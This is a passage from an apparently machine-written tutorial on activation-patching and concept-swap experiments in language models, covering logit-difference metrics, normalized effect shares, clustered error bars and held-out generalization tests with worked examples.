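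The strength $\alpha$ in the coordinate swap raises the same issue. At $\alpha=0.5$, the Lyon state has equal amounts of France and China (1.6 each), so the model may still answer "Paris". At $\alpha=1$, the two amounts swap. At $\alpha=2$, they become $-1.7$ for France and 4.9 for China, and the state's length grows from 3.63 to 4.57. Real prompts may never produce such a state, but doubling the strength did increase the number of successful swaps in the tests on countries, months, animals and number words.

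A strong edit may show that a direction can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches that answer. Trying several strengths and reporting only the best also makes the result look better than it should. It helps to measure the strength on partner prompts or choose it on separate prompts, then report results for a few strengths on either side. An effect that grows steadily up to $\alpha=1$ is more convincing than one that appears suddenly at $\alpha=4$.

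### Swaps in five models

The largest published comparison of removing, adding and replacing comes from Gong and colleagues, who tested their Concept Lens directions on 1,200 pairs of two-hop prompts. The prompts in a pair ask for the same relation but have different intermediate concepts, $C$ and $D$. The researchers replaced $C$ with $D$ in one prompt and $D$ with $C$ in the other, which gave 2,400 directed trials in each of five models. Leaving aside which positions they edited, the full replacement is

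$$h' = h-(v_C^{\top}h)\,v_C+\beta_D v_D,\qquad \beta_D=|v_D^{\top}h_D|,$$

where both directions have length one and $h_D$ is the state at the end of the unedited partner prompt. This sets the strength without tuning it to the outcome. The edit isn't a coordinate swap, because it removes the whole projection on $C$, including any overlap with $D$. Applied to the Lyon and Wuhan states, it would give $(1.68,2.64,2)$ instead of $(2.12,2.16,2)$.

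They scored each edit in three ways. P@10 is the share of trials in which the partner's answer was among the ten most likely tokens after the edit. S@10 is the share in which the source prompt's answer was still among them. CS@10, the clean-swap rate, is the share in which the partner's answer was in the top ten and the source answer was not. Each cell below gives P@10 / S@10 / CS@10 as rounded percentages.

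| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement, J-lens | 46 / 17 / 38 | 60 / 4 / 59 | 48 / 12 / 44 | 49 / 16 / 42 | 28 / 32 / 16 |
| Full replacement, R-lens | 50 / 14 / 44 | 61 / 4 / 59 | 46 / 13 / 42 | 50 / 17 / 43 | 31 / 30 / 19 |
| Add $D$ only, J-lens | 40 / 39 / 22 | 58 / 8 / 55 | 41 / 26 / 32 | 43 / 39 / 25 | 20 / 49 / 7 |
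| Delete $C$ only, J-lens | 4 / 33 / 2 | 5 / 42 / 2 | 4 / 32 / 1 | 5 / 30 / 1 | 5 / 43 / 1 |
| Add a random direction | 4 / 90 / 2 | 2 / 93 / 1 | 3 / 93 / 1 | 4 / 97 / 2 | 5 / 97 / 1 |

Full replacement produced clean swaps in 15.7 to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens. The J-lens and the R-lens gave similar results, but Qwen3.6-27B did much worse than the other models with both.

Deleting the source concept usually pushed its answer out of the top ten, but the partner's answer appeared there in only 4 to 5% of trials, about as often as with a random direction. In those trials, the partner's answer may already have been likely. The deletion results are consistent with the model needing the source concept, but also with general damage to the model. Adding the partner concept raised the partner's answer in the ranking, and deletion mostly helped by removing the original answer.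 In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the source concept as well as adding the partner concept lowered S@10 from 39% to 17% but raised P@10 only from 40% to 46%.

The random edit only adds a vector, with the same strength as the real one, so the fair comparison is with the add-only row. Adding the real direction brought the partner's answer into the top ten in 20 to 58% of trials, against 2 to 5% for random directions, so an edit of that size doesn't promote the partner's answer just by disturbing the state. The table has no equivalent control for deletion, so the fall in S@10 is harder to interpret.

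The Llama-3.3-70B results also show why a falling rank doesn't always mean the model has lost the original answer. Adding the partner concept left the source answer in the top ten in only 8% of trials, compared with 42% after deleting the source concept. The source answer can drop out of the top ten because the edit raises ten other tokens above it, even if its own logit hasn't changed.

Template lens directions had fairly good readout scores when the right concept was among the candidates, but the same full replacement gave clean swaps in only 1.4 to 9.8% of trials. A direction that reads a concept well can therefore be a poor one for changing it. The low rate may be due to the whitening step, which favours directions in which states vary little. The amount measured on the partner prompt, and therefore the edit, may then be small.

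The top-ten threshold makes these rates hard to compare with the 54 to 70% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for two-hop swaps, where the new answer had to rank first. With any threshold, counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), for example, patching one attention output raised the other prompt's answer relative to the distractors about a seventh as much as patching the residual stream did.

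## Measuring the change in logit difference

The logit difference also registers a swap that narrows Paris's lead over Beijing without ending it. If $z_a$ is the logit of answer $a$, then for the source answer Paris and the target answer Beijing it is

$$\mathrm{LD}=z_{\text{Paris}}-z_{\text{Beijing}}.$$

A model turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total for the whole vocabulary. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

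$$\log\frac{p_{\text{Paris}}}{p_{\text{Beijing}}}=\log\frac{e^{z_{\text{Paris}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Beijing}}}}=z_{\text{Paris}}-z_{\text{Beijing}}=\mathrm{LD}.$$

The logit difference is therefore the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. At a difference of 6, Paris is about 400 times as probable as Beijing. At 0 they are equally probable, and at −2 Beijing is about seven times as probable as Paris. The formula doesn't include the probability of any other word, so the measure is specific to these two answers but can't detect a shift to a third.

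### Why logits suit these edits

Each attention layer and MLP adds a vector to the residual stream, so the final state is a sum. If we hold the scaling in the final normalization fixed, the logit difference is the inner product of that sum with one vector, $u_{\text{Paris}}-u_{\text{Beijing}}$. Each added vector then changes the logit difference by an amount that doesn't depend on the other vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points. This additivity is only approximate, because the scaling depends on the whole state and later layers may compensate for an edit.

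The same change in logit difference can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. If Paris and Beijing were the only possible answers, the probability of Paris would be $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$. Lowering the logit difference from 6 to 4 would reduce that probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, while lowering it from 1 to −1 would reduce it from 73% to 27%, a drop about 30 times as large. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar range, in which adding 2 to a logit raises a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

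Choosing between probability and logit difference can change what an experiment appears to find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two measures on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They replaced the subject of a prompt with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, then restored the original MLP outputs at one token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

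Probability can also hide effects that make an answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda examined an attention head known to push the model away from the right name in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The head stood out when they measured logit difference, but not when they measured probability. Likewise, Beijing's probability in the Lyon prompt starts near zero, so an edit that pushed it down further would seem to do nothing if measured by probability.

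Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures give different results. They are wary of using accuracy and rank for exploration, because an edit can have a large effect without crossing a threshold, or a small effect that happens to cross it. They find accuracy more reasonable for confirming a hypothesis, because we care about whether the model answers correctly. The map of layers and positions should therefore use the logit difference, and the final test should report both logit difference and accuracy.

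### The share of the full change

A fall of 8 logits is impressive if the Lyon and Wuhan prompts differ by 11, and less so if they differ by 30. Dividing by that difference gives the normalized effect:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{swap}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{partner}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here "clean" is the unedited Lyon prompt and "partner" is the unedited Wuhan prompt. In an invented example, the logit difference between Paris and Beijing is 6 on the clean prompt, −5 on the partner prompt and −2 after the swap. The swap has moved it by 8, which is 73% of the 11-point gap between the two prompts. The last two columns of the table treat Paris and Beijing as the only answers, and the half-strength row assumes that half the edit has half the effect.

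| Run (invented numbers) | Logit difference | Share of full change | Probability of Paris | Share of full change, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 6 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Random direction | 5.7 | 3% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Half-strength swap | 2 | 36% | 88% | 12% |
| Full swap | −2 | 73% | 12% | 89% |
| Partner prompt | −5 | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |

If we measure the effect by probability, doubling the strength of the swap seems to make it more than seven times as effective, because the second half of the edit moves the model past the point where the two answers are equally likely.

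Many papers reverse this scale. They start from a corrupted prompt and restore part of the clean run, so 0 means the corrupted result and 1 means the clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the denominator separately, as the spread between the two prompts, and states that the logit difference should be positive on one prompt and negative on the other. These signs are worth checking first, because if a pair of prompts fails the check, there is no clear preference to overturn.

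The 73% measures the change in logit difference, not the share of prompts whose answer changed or the share of the model's computation that runs through France. The remaining 27% could be missing because the model links Lyon directly to Paris, because the direction captures the country poorly, or because the edited position carries only part of what the answer depends on. Patching the whole state at the same position helps distinguish the last explanation from the others. If that patch also produced only about 75% of the change, the swap would have achieved nearly all that an edit at that position could. In Merin's test, which counted changed answers instead of measuring logits, replacing the whole state produced the partner's capital in 85% of pairs, slightly more than the 79% from replacing only the country's part.

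Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, used the share to find where a model reads a fact stated in its prompt. One prompt gave a dog's name as Pepper and asked for it, and a second used Rocky instead. Jumle copied states from the Pepper run into the Rocky run and measured how much of the flip from Rocky to Pepper each patch recovered. Patching the word "dog" in the question recovered 0.00 at every layer of two small Qwen models, while patching the name itself recovered 1.00 until the late layers. The 0.00 and the depth at which patching the name stops having an effect (around layer 19 of 24 in one model) are more informative than the 1.00, because the name is the only token that differs between the prompts, so patching it early amounts to changing the input.

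$R$ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes for its own version. A negative value means the edit strengthened the original preference. A value above 1 means the edit moved the logit difference past its value on the partner prompt, which a double-strength swap could easily do. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) averages the share over both directions of each replacement. For the capital test, this would mean swapping France for China in the Lyon prompt and China for France in the Wuhan prompt. If a model generally leans towards Paris, the second swap will be easier than the first, so it is better to report the two results separately before averaging them.

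### Three ways to reach the same difference

The logit difference can fall because Beijing's logit rises, Paris's logit falls, or both, and a third city may have a higher logit than either. In the next invented example, three edits all produce a logit difference of −2. Each logit is given relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

| Run (invented numbers) | Paris | Beijing | Rome | "the" | Logit difference | Top answer |
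|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 6 | Paris |
| Swap works as predicted | 13 | 15 | 10 | 10 | −2 | Beijing |
| Paris collapses | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | −2 | "the" |
| Rome takes first place | 13 | 15 | 17 | 10 | −2 | Rome |

Only the first edit supports the claim that the model looked up China's capital. After the second, the model no longer answers with a city. The third may have promoted capitals in general, or a single capital that happens to lie close to the edit.

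Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the collapse is a common false positive. An edit that damages the model makes its output more uniform across tokens, which shrinks the lead of whichever answer was ahead. An edit that only broke the model could leave it with no preference between Paris and Beijing, giving a logit difference of 0, which in the worked example already counts as 6/11, or 55%, of the full change.

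Reporting both logits shows the collapse, provided researchers first subtract the average logit from each. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's output unchanged, so raw logits from two runs are not strictly comparable. Log-probabilities don't have this problem, but a word's log-probability can rise just because another word became less likely. In the row where Paris's logit collapses, Beijing's logit stays at 12, yet its log-probability rises from −6.0 to −2.2 if the four words shown are the only options.

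In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) show how to report the two parts. They asked whether one expert (a subnetwork) in a mixture-of-experts model could restore a fact by itself. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they compared the logit of "Virginia" with the logit of the false alternative "Milan". They added noise to the prompt's subject, then restored either a layer's whole output or one expert's contribution at the last token.

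In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average, and restoring a single expert raised it by 0.46. Most of the expert's effect came from the true answer's logit, which rose by 0.39, while the false answer's fell by 0.07. The true answer became more probable in 67% of cases but never became the model's first choice. A gain of 0.46 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by only about 1.6, which is a real effect but far too small to determine the answer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the chosen expert helped less than the other active one, and the layer's effect came from the two together. The whole-layer increase of 0.46, viewed alone, would have looked like a similar success.

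The top answer and the target's rank show whether Rome has replaced the original answer. Top-ten scores such as P@10 and CS@10 can miss this because they would accept Beijing in second place. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues list the five most likely tokens before and after the edit, with their log-probabilities, for individual examples.

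Another check compares Beijing with many capitals at once. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten levels of confidence as possible answers, and subtracts the average logit of the other nine from the logit of the original level. The equivalent here is Beijing's logit minus the average logit of all the other capitals in the test except Paris. An edit that raises every capital's logit equally would leave this difference unchanged, while a successful swap to China should increase it.

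KL divergence from the clean run can't distinguish a good swap from damage, but researchers can also measure how far the edited output $P_{\text{swap}}$ is from the partner's output:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{partner}}\,\|\,P_{\text{swap}})=\sum_a P_{\text{partner}}(a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{partner}}(a)}{P_{\text{swap}}(a)}.$$

If the swap works, this quantity should be much smaller than it is for the unedited Lyon prompt. It would stay large if Rome or "the" came first. Even this version can't replace the logit difference, because changes unrelated to capitals also affect it.

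### Answers of several tokens

*Beyond Patching* scores names of several tokens by their first token alone. This is adequate when that token identifies the answer, as it did for Merin's 25 capitals, but it can count a wrong answer as right. For example, the predicted answer after a swap to India is New Delhi, but "New" could also begin New York. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, where the answers are numbers, scoring the leading digit also credits mixed answers that begin like the expected number and then continue differently. For its ablations, the study therefore generates and checks the complete number.

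To score a whole answer, researchers add the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(\text{New Delhi})=\log P(\text{New})+\log P(\text{Delhi}\mid\text{New}).$$

To get the second term, they feed "New" to the model with the edit still in place. Raw logits can't be summed this way, because the total that turns logits into probabilities differs from one step to the next. Longer answers tend to have lower scores, but much of that penalty is the same before and after the edit, so it cancels when they compute the change.

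If two answers share a first token, researchers can put that token in the prompt and compare what follows. For "San José" and "San Salvador", they could end the prompt with "San" and compare "José" with "Salvador". This would show less than an ordinary comparison, because the result would apply only when the answer already begins with "San". *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* uses a similar method, starting the model's reply with "I became slightly" and comparing the first tokens of "safer" and "riskier".

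### When the clean and partner values are close

The normalized share becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose a swap changes the logit difference by 8 for a pair of prompts that differ by 11, and by 0.6 for a pair that differ by only 0.2. The shares are 73% and 300%, which average 186%, even though the swap hardly affected the second pair. Dividing the average change by the average difference gives 4.3/5.6, or 77%, which is a fairer summary. Lu and colleagues calculate the expert's share of the layer's effect this way.

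The other common remedy is to filter out pairs with small denominators. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this before computing the share, which reduced one of its sets from 256 pairs to 229. Lu and colleagues required a logit difference of at least 1 on the clean prompt and a fall of at least 0.5 after adding noise. They had to go through 390 facts for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to find 256 that qualified for each model. Filters this strict might have produced the contrast between the models, so they halved both thresholds, repeated the analysis on 512 facts per model, and found the same pattern.

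*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the division by counting how often the model still ranks the right item above the wrong one after the patch. For capitals, this is the share of prompts on which Beijing has a higher logit than Paris, so it depends only on the sign of the logit difference. The share always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

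In a capital test that keeps only correctly answered prompts, small denominators should be rare, since one prompt favours Paris and the other Beijing. They are more likely in the separate group of prompts that the model got wrong, so the plain change in logits is safer for that group.

### Comparing each prompt with its own control

The random direction in the worked example moved the logit difference by 0.3, against 8 for the real swap. The natural quantity to average over prompts is the gap between them, $d_i$, which is 7.7 here. With $n$ independent prompts and an average gap of $\bar d$, its standard error is

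$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons of this kind when two models answer the same questions, because they can reduce noise without extra model runs. The reduction depends on how strongly the two results are correlated across prompts. It may be small in a comparison with a random direction that has almost no effect on any prompt. It should be larger when researchers compare a J-lens swap with a difference-of-means swap, since both would have less effect on a city with a strong direct link to its capital. Pairing also ensures that the difference isn't due to one method being tested on easier prompts.

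Prompts about the same country are not independent, though. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that related questions break both the ordinary standard error and a simple bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the individual questions. Its remedy is the clustered standard error, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out in full. Applied to the gaps, with $c$ for the country, it is

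$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}.$$

The added term is positive when prompts about the same country tend to be above or below average together.

Formulas like this one rely on large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal distribution, including those that account for clustering, fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. A test with 25 countries is well below that. A simple alternative is to average the gaps within each country and treat the 25 averages as the data. If they had a standard deviation of 3 logits (another invented number), the standard error would be $3/\sqrt{25}=0.6$. The 95% interval around 7.7 would then run from about 6.5 to 8.9, using the larger multiplier that the t-distribution gives for 25 values.

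Researchers can also bootstrap by country. They draw 25 countries at random with replacement, keep all the prompts for each one, recompute the average, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval, which may still be somewhat too narrow with so few countries. Because each swap involves two countries, researchers can more carefully draw source and target countries separately and count each pair once for every combination of draws that produces it.

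Lu and colleagues did the equivalent for types of fact, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters, averaging within each type and then resampling the types. They also used a sign-flip test. If the real patch were no better than its control, each gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so they flipped the signs at random thousands of times and checked how often the average was as large as the real one. They mainly compared the expert with other active experts in the same layer. In a further control, they gave the model the same expert's contribution from a different fact. The right fact's contribution did better by 0.49 logits, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.75.

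If researchers fit the direction once and resample only the test prompts, none of these intervals covers the uncertainty in the direction itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends that researchers searching for the components behind a behaviour repeat the search on resampled data and report how much the result varies. The equivalent for a country swap would be to refit the France and China directions on resampled prompts and run the test again.

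### Deciding in advance what counts

Confidence intervals are also invalid if researchers keep adding cities until the result looks convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often researchers look at the data. When the test takes little compute, it is simpler to fix the number of prompts beforehand.

The threshold needs the same treatment. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference alongside each answer's log-probability, and calls a patching effect significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. This is a weak standard for a swap, because with enough prompts even the random direction's 0.3 logits would pass. Merin's registered threshold also set a minimum size for the effect.

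The minimum change in logit difference should be higher than a damaged model could reach. A damaged model could reach $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}/(\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{partner}})$ of the full change, or 55% in the worked example, so requiring "at least half of the full change" would be too lenient. A stricter rule might require the average logit difference to change sign, Beijing's own logit to rise, and the swap's effect to exceed the random direction's effect by at least 4 logits at the lower end of the interval. The worked example would meet the first and third conditions, but we can't tell from the logit difference alone whether it meets the second.

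## Testing new phrasings and new questions

A swap can meet all of these conditions and still work for only one wording. Suppose researchers build the France and Italy directions from prompts worded "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", and choose the layer and strength on prompts with the same wording. A good result then shows only that the edit changes answers to prompts worded that way. If the model uses a representation of France, the same swap should also work with a different wording or another French city, and perhaps when the question is about the country's official language.

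### What a direction picks up from its prompts

A difference of means keeps anything that varies along with the country. If Lyon is the only French city in the fitting prompts, the "France" mean also includes whatever is specific to Lyon. Averaging over more cities reduces this city-specific part. If the parts for different cities are about equally long and unrelated to one another, the average of $n$ of them is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as a single one, or about a third as long for ten cities. Averaging doesn't remove features that a country's cities share, though. If the French examples are all large cities and the Italian ones small towns, city size becomes part of the direction.

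Token position can affect the fitted direction in the same way. A five-token city name makes the prompt four tokens longer than a one-token name does. If one country's cities tend to have long names, a direction fitted at the last token may partly represent that token's position in the sentence.

The wording of the prompts can also affect the direction. If the model represents France a little differently when it is about to look up a capital, subtracting the average won't remove that difference, and the direction will be specific to capital questions. The direction may also contain "Paris", as described earlier.

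A J-lens vector is computed without task prompts, so it can't reflect their wording. But researchers still use task prompts to choose the layers, positions and strength, so a J-lens test also needs held-out prompts. Held-out prompts matter more when the direction comes from a mean or a probe, because the task prompts then determine the direction too.

### Splits of increasing difficulty

| What is new | Example | What a failure might mean |
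|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Lyon lies in a country whose capital is" | The direction or position suits only the original sentence |
| Cities | Fit on Lyon and Nantes, test on Marseille | The direction represents particular cities |
| Countries | Choose the settings on France and Italy, test on Peru and Kenya | The layer or strength suits only the first countries |
| Question | Fit on capitals, test on language, continent and currency | The direction contains the capital, or only the part of the country used to find it |
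| Language | Fit in English, test in Spanish | The direction represents an English word |

The order is approximate, and a single test can combine several rows. New countries need care because computing a mean for Peru requires prompts about Peru. Researchers can instead hold out countries when they choose the settings, or fit one shared subspace on 15 countries and apply it to 10 others. The J-lens supplies a vector for any country whose name is a single token.

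Each new question must have different answers for the source and the target. France and Italy share a currency and a continent, so swapping one for the other should not change the answer to either question. France and Japan differ in both.

The unedited model also needs to be tested again on every new wording. Shih and colleagues measured how much more often unedited models follow a false claim when the prompt states it confidently rather than doubtfully. The gap was 45 percentage points on facts about countries and 49 on facts about states. Adding redundant sentences that left the facts and possible answers unchanged reduced it to 12 and 7 points. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. A swap tested only on the longer prompts would have had only a small gap to change.

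They also tested authority directions on new wording. They built the directions from several kinds of cue, such as the phrase "unverified rumor", the credibility of the source, the evidence cited and how many people agree. Directions from each of these increased the effect of false claims that used the other kinds, in both Qwen and Llama. The exception was first-person confidence. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" barely affected Qwen's choices, and a direction built from that contrast had little effect anywhere. A direction is unlikely to work if the prompts used to fit it don't change the model's behavior.

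### What to fix before opening the final set

Researchers should divide the prompts into at least three sets: one for fitting the direction, one for choosing the settings and one that nobody runs until everything else is fixed. Before opening the final set, they should write down:

- how they compute each direction, and from which prompts
- the layers, token positions and strength of the edit
- which items they will drop, and which answers they will accept
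- the controls, the number of prompts and the result that will count as success.

If the swap fails on the final set and researchers then change the swap's strength, they have used that set to choose settings and need a new one for the final test. Merin handled this well when a test of whether a model's state follows an arithmetic operation failed on a case where the answer was known. Merin designed a replacement test, fixed its design, and judged it only on new problems, including some in a different model family.

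Analyses that researchers think of after seeing the results are still worth reporting if the researchers say so. For one experiment, Shih and colleagues disclose that they selected their comparisons from 113 outcomes and 52 paired contrasts after they knew the main result.

A direction can succeed on held-out facts without representing the intended concept. In another experiment, the same researchers fitted subspaces of one to four dimensions on 36 subjects, such as grass, and then tested them on 24 held-out subjects. On a scale where 1 means that the swap completely reverses the effect of authority, one dimension scored 0.33 and four scored 0.84. For comparison, they also built subspaces from shuffled authority labels. With two dimensions, all 99 shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one, and with four dimensions, 66 of 99 did. The extra dimensions worked on new subjects, but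 the experiment gave no good evidence that they represented authority.

### One swap under sixteen questions

The most direct way to test new questions is to keep the swap the same and change only the question in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, which covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four questions. Swapping each concept for each of the other three gives 12 swaps per question, or 192 trials across all 16 questions.

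For France and China, the researchers swapped the same two J-lens coordinates at every token, across the same band of middle layers, whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent. If the directions encoded only the capitals, the swap might change "Paris" to "Beijing", but there would be no reason for it to change the answer about language to "Chinese". They counted a trial as a success if the new concept's answer ranked first.

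| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All categories | 76 of 192 |
| All categories, double strength | 101 of 192 |

Swaps succeeded more often for months than for animals, where they rarely worked. The overall success rate of 40% is not very informative because it averages over categories as different as countries (88%) and number words (0%).

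The country result is good evidence that several different lookups can use one vector. It is weaker evidence about countries in general, because all 48 trials involve the same four countries. The prompts also name the country, so the experiment doesn't show that the swap would work across questions that identify the country only by one of its cities. A natural extension would be to ask for the language, continent and currency of "the country where the city of Lyon is located", using the same edit.

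When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, and the new concept's answer often appeared further down the ranking. This suggests that the edit was too weak rather than that it damaged the model. Doubling the edit's strength produced 25 more successes, which supports this explanation, although 91 trials still failed.

Smaller models can show the same pattern. In *JLence*, a single France-to-China swap changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. On the language question, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B gave "French" a probability of 0.63 before the swap and "Mandarin" a probability of 0.64 after it. The example covers only one pair of countries.

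*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined new questions with new wording. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of ten countries, it found a group of features in successive layers whose activity rose and fell together across the prompt. The groups came from fill-in prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by three worked examples, and were tested on direct questions with no examples.

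In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the named country's features and amplifying another country's produced the second country's answer in 98% of cases for capitals, 93% for currencies and 96% for languages. The average in Gemma-2-9B was 93%. Using only the most influential feature for each country lowered the 2B model's average from 96% to 83%, so a single direction may miss part of what the model uses.

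This test reworded the same questions. Deng and colleagues defined each country's group as the features that appeared in all the capital, currency and language prompts, which selects features that work for all three. A stricter version would build the groups from capitals and languages and keep currencies for the final test. Deng and colleagues also added correct answers that the scoring had rejected to their lists of acceptable answers after looking at intermediate results. That is reasonable while developing a test, but on a final set it could favour the edit.

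Some of their country pairs could not show an effect because both countries have the same answer. France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and the lists give English as the language of Nigeria, the UK and the US. These pairs make up 6 of the 90 possible swaps for each of the two questions, so they can't have raised the success rates much. In a test with four European countries, pairs that share a currency could account for most of the currency trials.

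### Workspace loading and the number words

Why did the same method work for countries and fail for number words? As mentioned earlier, the failures were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly present before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues measure this presence with workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the state and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over a set $P$ of token positions in the unedited run:

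$$\text{loading}(s)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P}\frac{v_s^{\top}h_t}{\lVert v_s\rVert\,\lVert h_t\rVert}.$$

$P$ contains the position of the concept's own word and the position where the model gives its answer. In the earlier three-number example, the Lyon state $(3,0.4,2)$ has a cosine of 0.83 with the France direction. Real values should be much lower, because the J-lens vectors active in a state together account for at most 10% of the variance.

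Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest. Loading predicts whether a swap succeeds partly because the coordinate swap makes a smaller edit when the source concept is weakly loaded. To test whether loading matters beyond this, researchers could make every edit the same size and see whether swaps of weakly loaded concepts still fail.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the number-word failures. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or its working representation of them may not line up with the vectors for words such as "three" and "seven".

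Another experiment in the same paper shows that number swaps can work. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage and asked how many characters were in a line, and it answered 46. After they swapped the J-lens coordinates of the forties for those of the sixties, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, the swap changed the answer from F to S. But these were two-digit counts that the model had worked out itself, and it may handle a small number named in the prompt differently.

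The clamping method described earlier could help distinguish the two readings. Researchers would use varied prompts to fit directions for the number words, then swap those directions. If the swap still worked with the J-lens coordinates clamped at their original values, the model would seem to be computing outside the J-lens directions. If clamping removed the effect, the representation the model uses would probably lie along J-lens vectors other than those for the number words. If the swap failed even without clamping, the question would stay open.

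In the capital test, recording the loading before the swap also helps to interpret a failure on a new sentence. A prompt that names only Lyon may well load "France" less strongly than one that says "France", and the loading may vary between wordings. If the loading is low, the edit may have been too small. If the loading is as high as in the original sentence and the swap still fails, it is more likely that the model isn't using that direction in the new sentence.

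### When the readout transfers and the effect does not

A direction can correctly identify a concept in a new setting but have almost no effect when researchers edit it. Shih and colleagues found this in the single-layer test described earlier, when they moved their authority directions between facts about states and facts about countries.

| | Fitted on states, tested on countries | Fitted on countries, tested on states |
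|---|---|---|
| Telling high from low authority (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.995–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Encoding retained | 92% | 90% |
| Natural gap in the model's choices | 45 points | 49 points |
| Largest effect of editing any one layer | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |

The encoding transferred almost completely, but the causal effect was close to zero. A readout that works on a new question is therefore poor evidence that a swap will work there. Some of the weak effect may come from editing only one layer rather than from moving the direction to a new kind of fact.

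Their comparison of colours with materials is cleaner because it repeats the edit over eight layers and includes a direction fitted on the questions being tested. The table shows how much of the gap between confident and doubtful claims each swap closed, where 200% would be a complete reversal.

| Direction fitted on | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 9% |
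| Materials | 21% | 57% |

Each direction worked poorly on the other kind of question, although the swap clearly works on both kinds. The colour direction closed 9% of the gap on materials, which is barely distinguishable from the 4% closed by the strongest of eight matched controls. The 74% on colours is somewhat inflated because that test reused the subjects that had supplied the direction, while the material test used 84 new objects.

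In all four cases, the researchers inserted amounts taken from the questions being tested. They also tried the opposite, keeping the material direction but setting it to amounts measured on colour prompts. Unlike the direction, the amounts carried over well, closing 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when the researchers broke the link between the amounts and the level of authority.

If a France-to-Italy direction fitted on capital questions fails on language questions, researchers can fit a second direction on separate language prompts and test that one. If it works, the model does use the country to answer language questions, and the first direction was too specific to capitals. If it also fails, the problem may be the layer, the position or the question itself.

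### New languages

A J-lens vector corresponds to a token, usually a word in one language, but it might represent a concept that the model also uses in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

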